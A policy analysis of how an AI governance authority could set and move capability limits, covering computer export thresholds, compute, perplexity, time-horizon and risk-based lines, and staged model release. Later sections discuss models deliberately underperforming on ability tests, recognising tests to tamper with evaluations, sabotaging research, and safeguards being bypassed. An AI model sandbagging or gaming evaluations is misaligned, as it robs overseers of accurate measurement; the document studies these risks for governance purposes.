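The report behind the 2002 increase predicted that ten named companies would soon sell 32-processor Itanium servers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defence Department's military computing needs.

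The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough. It conceded that the market had developed more slowly than expected, but argued that chips and clusters had already made computing power widely available. It left the military questions to the Defence Department, which cited a review in progress and did not address GAO's findings. The State Department admitted gaps in the analysis but denied that they undermined the main conclusion that the government could no longer control fast computers effectively.

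GAO was clearly right that the reports did not meet the law's requirements. The State Department's argument for the increase was better than the one in the president's report. It was based on clusters that people had already built, whereas the report relied on a sales forecast from companies that wanted the limit raised. But the failure of a control does not justify skipping the risk assessment, which could still help the armed forces decide what to prepare for. GAO had asked the Defence Department in 2000 to work out what countermeasures it needed.

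### A new unit in 2006

By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was out of date, but the 1997 law specified it as the unit. In December 2001 American officials told the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement that they could not support a European proposal to abolish the MTOPS limit, partly because American law required it. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing the unit would require changing the law.

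The government eventually replaced the measure of computer performance without changing the text of the 1997 law, which still refers to the old measure, MTOPS. The Wassenaar members agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005. The president sent Congress a report under the existing procedure in February 2006, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the new measure into effect on 24 April.

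The bureau explained that MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had come to perform in large quantities for multimedia. MTOPS therefore overstated these chips' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers and mattered more for national security.

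Adjusted peak performance is a weighted measure of how many trillion calculations per second (teraflops) a computer can perform on numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplies each vector processor's peak rate by 0.9 and every other processor's by 0.3, then adds the results. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops and a machine without vector processors reached at 2.5.

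Changing the unit also loosened the control. Every computer within the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS was within the new one, and so were some faster computers. The bureau acknowledged considering Chinese clusters that were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the official reasons again fell short of the law's requirements.

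Officials also had to convert the other thresholds in the regulations. For several, they found a chip whose old rating matched the threshold, calculated its adjusted peak performance and rounded up. They used the Intel 386 for a threshold of 6 MTOPS. They also discovered that they had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS threshold while raising the main limit. That threshold, which every controlled computer exceeded by 2006, was part of a rule on notifying Congress about sensitive sales to states accused of supporting terrorism.

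The 1997 law included a procedure for changing the number but not the unit. The government used the procedure five times by January 2002 while keeping a unit that its own experts had rejected. Experts who met in December 1997 had advised re-evaluating any measure every two years, but MTOPS remained the main measure for 15 years. An agreement that sets a technical limit should therefore schedule reviews of the unit as well as the value. It should also specify who can replace the unit and how to convert every threshold that depends on it.

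Even a limit measured in a better unit needs revising. The government raised the new limit through the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), each time after a report to Congress. Some experts had suggested to GAO that the limit could adjust automatically, for example by requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful. The government would then not have needed sellers' forecasts, but the limit would have risen with the market regardless of how dangerous the newly permitted machines were. An automatic rule would still need an independent risk assessment and someone with the power to stop an increase.

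## How the reserved capability line for AI could be moved

An authority that reopened AI development in stages would have to choose what to measure and how to move the line, as American officials did with computers. It could set the line by the compute used in training, the ability of the finished model, or the risk its developer creates. The choice of measure largely determines what happens if the authority leaves the line unchanged.

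### MIRI's compute thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four MIRI researchers, presents a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in MAGIC. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The researchers estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would ban repeating either run.

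The ban would apply to everyone, so there would be no international developer at first. But one of the possible conditions for lifting it is the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project". The ban could therefore be followed by an exclusive phase, in which the same capability limit would apply to everyone except the project.

### Why a fixed compute line opens by itself

If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run of C operations produces a model that would take C × gᵗ operations today. Scher and colleagues set g at three, based on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a line fixed at 10²⁴ operations would after two years allow models that need 9 × 10²⁴ operations today. The table applies the threefold rate to MIRI's line, along with Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold and the two ends of Epoch's range.

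| Yearly efficiency gain | What a fixed 10²⁴ line allows after two years, in today's FLOP | Line needed after two years to hold capability still | Years until today's 10²⁴ model needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁶ | 10²² | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 |

Even at the threefold rate, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B within the limit after about 18 months. The last column matters because runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. At Epoch AI's central rate, after two years anyone could use an unreported run to train a model as capable as the strongest that MIRI's draft would allow today.

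A fixed compute line therefore already lets outsiders build more capable systems over time, and the authority might have to lower the line to keep the opening slow. If efficiency triples each year and the authority wants outsiders' effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) only to double, it must multiply the line by two thirds each year. After two years the line would be at 4.4 × 10²³, less than half its original level, yet outsiders could build systems that would take 4 × 10²⁴ today. Many people would probably mistake the lower line for a tighter restriction.

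The rules on encryption and the MTOPS limit on computers became stricter in effect when officials did nothing, so companies had to lobby for each relaxation. A compute line would become looser if left unchanged, so a state that wants an early opening need only block the decision to lower it. MIRI's draft agreement would put the United States and China on an Executive Council that governs it. If both had to approve each reduction, either could open the field by refusing.

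A treaty could prevent this by lowering the line automatically and requiring a vote to stop the reductions. The drafters would still need an estimate of g, which the international developer could provide by training a model at the line each year with the best methods it knew and comparing the result with the previous year's.

That estimate could also change during the phase. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that algorithms might improve much more slowly if developers could not increase the scale of training, because some new methods emerge only at larger scales. He also notes contrary evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found no foreseeable bottlenecks when it examined progress at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing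 about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders allowed to use strong models for research could therefore cause the line to loosen faster.

### Restricting research and computing power in use

Besides lowering the line, an authority could slow improvements in methods. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, while allowing work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so an authority might detect much of it through interviews and whistleblower protections. In runs that need approval, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods.

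A schedule of reductions cannot replace these restrictions entirely, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. An approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that it would fall below any practical line.

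Lowering the line also makes enforcement harder. MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore have to fall along with the line.

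A milder alternative is to limit how much computing power companies use to improve AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027, checked by independent auditors, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The auditors would need a definition of improvement that companies could not evade by renaming their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. A cap would suit an opening that must allow some research, though it would slow the drift rather than stop it.

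A training limit also doesn't cover the computing power used to run a model. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and they often do better with more computing power for each answer, so a developer can stay within the limit during training and make the model more capable afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could weaken their proposed agreement. They focus on preventing dangerous models from being trained because controlling how people use them would require more intrusive measures.

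An authority could partly allow for this by testing each model with as much computing power as a well-funded user might buy. A company that provides access to a model can also cap what each customer spends, which it cannot do once others hold the weights.

### Lines based on measured ability

An ability line would limit what a model can do, however little compute went into it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and its perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A perplexity of ten means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

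A line based on perplexity would not loosen if developers found ways to train equally good predictors with less compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity a clear improvement on compute. But researchers measure perplexity after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not capture the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

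Kaplan's figures, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his article, show that loss can be a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it the stronger model, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

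Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, at a given perplexity, open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If this carried over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The authority would still have to lower the cap to hold capability constant.

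An index of this kind could itself define the line. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests an index focused on risky abilities, especially the ability to automate AI research. Some of the tests should be private so that companies cannot train for them.

METR's time horizons are a more intuitive measure of ability. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. In March 2025, METR had estimated the doubling time at about seven months.

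The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a nominal 24-hour line might actually be anywhere from 10 to 55 hours.

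At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. An authority choosing roughly where to put the line can tolerate that, but a company just above the line would have good grounds to contest the result. Since nobody can test a model before it exists, ability lines seem better suited to deciding when to move a compute line than whether a training run may start.

### A line based on assessed risk

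The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government regulate risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit.

Its example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. The assessors expect this period to last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three leading companies, that risk averages roughly 1 per cent a month for each. The project calls such a limit "enormously high" and compares it with American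 aviation rules, which allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The arithmetic is correct if the period lasts 18 months, because three companies would then run 54 company-months of risk, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is about 42 per cent. But the regulation is meant to slow development. If the same period took three years, a constant risk of 1 per cent a month per company would add up to 66 per cent, not far below the risk of going at full speed. Cumulative risk matters even more for an international authority, which might operate for decades. A single developer that ran a 1 per cent risk every month for ten years would have a 70 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

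An authority should fix the total risk it will accept and divide it among months and developers. To keep the total to 1 per cent over ten years, it would have to limit the risk to about 1 in 12,000 per month, and each new vetted developer would have to take a share of that monthly limit. Nobody can currently estimate such small probabilities with any confidence.

A risk line suits a staged opening well because the permitted level of risk can stay the same while better safety methods allow more capable systems. It also gives companies a reason to choose a safer but less efficient design, which a compute limit does not.

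The AI Futures Project has several objections to its own scheme. The scheme depends on competent assessors whom the government takes seriously, and companies would press the assessors to report low risks. A government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. Assessments of near-term risk might miss the harm done when rivals steal or copy a model, and they would do little to encourage long-term safety research. The project also notes that METR's existing risk reports lack the numerical estimates the scheme requires.

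These objections are strong enough to rule out using assessed risk as the only line for now. It would work better as a veto. A compute limit would determine which training runs may start, tests of ability would show how far that limit had drifted, and risk assessors could stop a planned increase in the limit.

### Step size and waiting time

The size of each step should be measured in effective compute or measured ability, because the same nominal increase means different things in different years. Each step should also be larger than the measurement error. If the upper estimate of a model's time horizon is 2.3 times the central one, a single doubling would be too small to detect reliably. Two doublings would be easier to detect, but they would allow about seven months of progress at the current pace.

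Waiting between steps helps only if the capability that the line allows stays constant during the wait. If the authority raised a compute limit tenfold and then waited a year, at Epoch AI's central rate outsiders would end the year with 100 times as much effective compute as before the change. The authority would not know which part of the increase had caused any trouble. To prevent this, it would have to keep lowering the nominal limit during the wait.

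The wait must also be long enough for developers to build something. Finke cites a planned time of 12 months for the fastest gigawatt-scale data centre and about four months for the fastest frontier facility completed so far. Developers who needed new buildings might not have trained a model within six months of an increase, so six months without incident would be weak evidence that the increase was safe. Anthropic will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). That may be long enough to find obvious faults in a model, but not to see the gradual effects of letting more companies build one.

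### Evidence and measurement

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting restrictions, including a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. These are conditions for ending a halt, and it would be unreasonable to require all of them before any single tenfold step.

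During an exclusive phase, the international developer could build the models that others would be allowed to build at the next step and test the proposed safeguards on them. The authority would then not have to guess from weaker systems how well the safeguards would work. It would still need separate evidence that outside companies had adequate security and would use the safeguards properly.

The international developer should not judge these tests alone, since it might want to keep its monopoly. But outside assessors may not be able to publish the evidence for their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help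 other developers move faster.

An international authority would also have reason to withhold the evidence that justified moving the line, since publishing it might help outsiders build stronger models. Assessors from several member states could examine the evidence in secret, but everyone else would have to trust their conclusions.

Ability tests also fail if a model deliberately performs badly. A company might train it to do so, or it might do so without anyone intending it. METR (2026) warned in February that capable models may limit their performance, and reported improving the automated monitors it uses to catch them. The AI Futures Project proposes two further checks. Assessors could briefly train the model on the tested tasks, which may bring out an ability it was withholding. They could also have AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that staff had trained it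 to underperform.

According to the project, these methods would probably work against companies. They seem less certain to work against a model that can recognise the extra training as a test, and METR has begun exploring how well AI systems can reason about tampering with evaluations. A line based on training compute avoids this problem, because a model's behaviour in tests does not change how many operations went into training it. That is a good reason to keep such a line even if better measures of ability become available.

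### Finke's conditions and recommendation

Finke graded seven kinds of relaxation condition on accuracy (how well the condition tracks the real risk), verifiability (how clearly the parties can tell whether they have met it), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves to states) and precedent (the record of similar clauses in earlier treaties).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
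|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

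Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If the grades are worth one, two and three points and the criteria are weighted four, three, two and one in that order, preparedness scores highest with 23 points, followed by the absence of incidents with 21. With equal weights, a fixed time limit scores highest. The result therefore depends on how much the parties fear the risk, and governments that doubt the risk will probably prefer a time limit.

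Two of the grades look too generous for an exclusive phase. Creating a global project would be useless as a condition, because the phase begins with one. The absence of incidents is graded medium for accuracy, though Finke himself doubts that a safe record under restrictions would be strong evidence about development without them. Incidents are also hard to attribute. The AI Risk Repository, which he cites, attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors, but it can be unclear whether the system, its user or its maker was responsible.

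Finke recommends leaving the conditions to a new organisation, which would propose them during an initial five years of restrictions. The delay would help because the organisation could see how safety research fares under the restrictions before writing the conditions.

But if the limit stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP, much of the opening would happen before those conditions existed. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would rise 243-fold in five years. Developers could then stay within the limit while training models that would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about 12 times the compute used for GPT-4. With tenfold yearly gains, they could train models that would take 10²⁹ FLOP today. Finke recognises that a compute cap does not stop progress, but his recommendation lacks the schedule it needs for lowering the cap.

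A deadlock would end the agreement, so a government that wanted the restrictions to lapse could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the two-year extension. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of parties might be enough to move to the next phase. This would help if no single state in that subset had a veto.

Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outside country acquiring enough chips to catch up. He bases the notice period on the shortest time in which a data centre has been completed. Four months is shorter than about 72 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. It is also slightly longer than the current doubling time for METR's time horizons, so a longer notice period could leave the parties far behind a country that kept developing AI at the current pace. Finke would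 omit the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### OpenAI's call for evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits that would loosen over time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would apply to competing companies, and there would be no exclusive developer.

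*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shared limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grew and as human abilities increased. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, they would have to show they could still reliably monitor what their models were doing. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

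OpenAI would measure progress with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from models' step-by-step reasoning. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) adds that perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces. An authority could reduce these differences by testing every model itself on the same secret text and scoring the results per character. A more basic problem would remain, because a good score for predicting text does not show what a model will do when it can act on a computer.

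*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That criticism is fair to the proposal as published, which lets each company decide what counts as sufficient. It is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that loosens only after a demanding test can still stop a company that fails it. The proposal's reference to growing human abilities is another weakness, because if these include what people can do with AI's help, each new model would help to justify the next. An exclusive phase could provide the enforcer that the proposal lacks, but its members would still have to agree on the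 first numerical limit and decide whose abilities count.

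## Releasing older model generations first

States that cannot agree on a number for the reserved capability line could define it by reference to existing models. The international developer would keep its newest models to itself and release the ones it had already surpassed. States would then mainly have to negotiate the release lag, the time between the developer completing a model and others being allowed to build or hold an equally capable one.

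### GPT-2, February to November 2019

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs of text, in stages. It had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights. In February it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would misuse the larger ones, for example to write fake news. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

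OpenAI's report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the time between releases allowed it to study risks and benefits as the models grew. According to VentureBeat, the company wanted to use what it learned from the smaller versions to decide about the larger ones. In August, OpenAI expected to publish the largest version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

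It went ahead in November. Synced (2019), a technology news site, lists the findings that OpenAI published with the final version. People found the model's text convincing, and someone could fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material) for misuse. Software had trouble telling its text from human writing, more so with the larger versions. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also conceded that it could not know of every threat and that determined groups could build similar models without its help.

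CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several outsiders replicated GPT-2 wholly or partly while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but later changed his mind.

GPT-2's clean record on misuse is weak evidence about later models, because OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. The detection finding is more useful. Detectors trained on a larger model's text worked better, so a defender who holds a stronger model than the public can prepare for what the public will get next. GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent because OpenAI staged the release by size and held back its best model, whereas an international developer would release a model only after building a better one.

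### Three ways to open an old generation

The authority could let others build models as capable as the old one. It would have to set the compute limit at what such a model needs now, which may be far less than the original took. Each company would also produce a new model with its own faults, so the old model's good record would be little evidence of how the new ones will behave.

With hosted access, the international developer can still monitor and withdraw the old model. But the host sees users' data and may change or retire a model they depend on.

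Publishing the weights removes that dependence, as the British government's AI Security Institute points out in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone could run the model privately for the cost of the computing, but the authority could never recall it. Hosted access is therefore the better first step, particularly because it produces the evidence needed to decide whether to publish the weights.

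### The case for opening old models first

An older model may have a record of outside use. Such a record can reveal faults that tests before release missed, because some faults appear only after many people have used a model for many purposes. Under a design like MAGIC, with its sealed facility, the record would exist only if the developer had first offered hosted access. It would also come from use with safeguards in place, and people with the weights could remove those safeguards.

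The second attraction is that defenders would have stronger models than those being released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and at first limited access to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to the Anthropic paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after the announcement, the paper reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had similar abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but its account of a head start of several months is consistent with independent measurements.

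Z.ai used a short release lag of its own, holding back a new model's weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners access first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company then published the weights under a licence with few restrictions. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but it gives the owners of vulnerable systems very little time to repair them.

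Even a long lag protects only people whose systems are repaired during it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack a popular web browser by studying security fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. Stronger models existed at the time, but they did not help people still waiting for the update. The authority should therefore set the lag partly by how long repairs take to reach ordinary users.

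### How far behind others are already

A release lag matters only in comparison with the natural lag, which is how far behind outsiders would be if nobody gave them anything. The gap between open and closed models gives a rough estimate of the natural lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

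Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months using METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for tests whose questions are public, so the private results may be more accurate.

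The gap also depends on the subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry compared models' cybersecurity skills for Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this put it between closed models from March and April, while the leaders had reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

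If the natural lag is four months, a rule that opened models after three months would give outsiders little that they would not soon have had anyway. A two-year lag would hold them back by about 20 months, and the authority would also have to stop them from building equivalents themselves. The gaps above are measured from a model's public release, but the release lag is measured from the model's completion, which may come some time earlier. The natural lag is therefore longer when measured from completion.

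An exclusive phase would also change the natural lag. The AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind the United States, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. Outsiders would probably fall further behind if the international developer kept its newest models entirely private. Selling hosted access to those models would help outsiders keep up, however long the official lag was.

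Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, doubts that governments can delay the spread of such models at all. It calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on better cybersecurity. That view is reasonable in 2026, when companies in several countries publish strong models. An effective exclusive phase would remove most of those suppliers, but if enough of them kept publishing, the authority's release lag would restrain only the people who obeyed it. Governments would need better defences in either case, since a lag only gives them time to build those defences.

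### Why an old model does not stay old

People can improve a model long after its developer has finished it. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, having built it from the same base model with extensive further training, according to VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities*. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from February in cybersecurity. Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 between closed models from March and April. The two organisations used different tests, but further training seems to have brought the same base model level with closed models at least a month newer.

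Better tools also help, such as software that lets a model run programs, check its own work and keep notes during a long task. More computing power while the model is running helps too, but it does not make up for every missing skill. In one AISI test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, using up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model as far as step 11 and then stalled.

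Meanwhile, the price of a given AI ability falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75 per cent on a science exam at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

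These figures compare the cheapest model available at each date, so they show how soon a small group can afford an ability that only a large company could afford before. They do not mean that running an old model itself becomes 13 times cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

### What remains of a two-year lag

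Suppose the international developer completes a model in January 2030 and publishes its weights in January 2032, and outsiders then retrain it with 2032 methods. Ivanov's figure of 52 per cent (range 35 to 75) for progress at a fixed perplexity roughly indicates the gain. If retraining recovers that share of two years' progress, the upgraded model is about 11.5 months behind the frontier (24 × (1 − 0.52)).

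| Share of progress that retraining recovers | Effective lag after a nominal 24 months | Nominal lag needed for an effective 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 35 per cent | 15.6 months | 37 months |
| 52 per cent | 11.5 months | 50 months |
| 75 per cent | 6 months | 96 months |

The calculation is only a guide because Ivanov compared different models and did not retrain old ones. Outsiders would also gain less if the international developer kept its newer training methods secret.

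Lower prices would reduce the lag further for some tasks. If prices fall 13-fold a year, work that costs $1,000 in 2030 will cost about $6 in 2032, so the same budget will buy 169 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁹, or 82 per cent. If prices fall fivefold a year, the budget will buy 25 attempts and the chance is 22 per cent. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check whether each one succeeded, as with finding a flaw in software. They do not help if the model cannot do the task at all. Part of the fall in price comes from better training, so this effect overlaps with the gain from retraining.

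A lag counted only in months could also force the release of a dangerous model. If the international developer discovered a serious danger and stopped building, a two-year rule would still require it to release its newest model two years later. The authority could avoid this by requiring the old model to be less capable than the newest model defenders could use, by a set margin, as well as meeting a minimum age. To test this, the developer would upgrade the old model with the best current methods and a generous computing budget, then compare the two. A margin of 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, equals about a year's progress at the rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

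### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project has suggested barring companies, starting with American ones, from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. They could still sell newer models to the public.

The project modelled the nine-month rule and compared it with one that required companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on published safety research. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress while AI was less capable and slower progress later, when, in the project's view, delay is worth more. It also had a larger effect if AI research accelerated sharply, because a nine-month-old model is further behind the newest one when progress is faster. On METR's current trend, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest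 one can. If time horizons doubled half as fast, the older model could handle tasks more than 40 per cent as long.

The project expects companies would often release a model publicly before using it for research. If an international developer offered early hosted access, outside users would have months to find faults before the model helped build its successor. The rule would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or shape the next model to its own ends.

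Enforcement would depend on auditors who could tell when a model was assisting AI research. The project favors exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research but would drop them if companies exploited them. An authority would also have to count a model's age from its latest training. Otherwise, a company could retrain one base model every month and still call it nine months old.

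## Opening narrow AI systems before general ones

An authority could also reopen AI development by domain, letting anyone build narrow systems for a single domain such as protein structure, weather, materials or medical imaging, while general systems above the reserved capability line stayed with the international developer. MAGIC, the consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, would leave narrow AI unrestricted from the start. They also suggest that MAGIC itself could begin with narrow scientific systems, check the results for safety before releasing them, and move on to general systems later.

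Opening narrow systems first makes sense if they are safe enough for others to develop and if they provide much of what people want from AI. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how "narrow" is defined.
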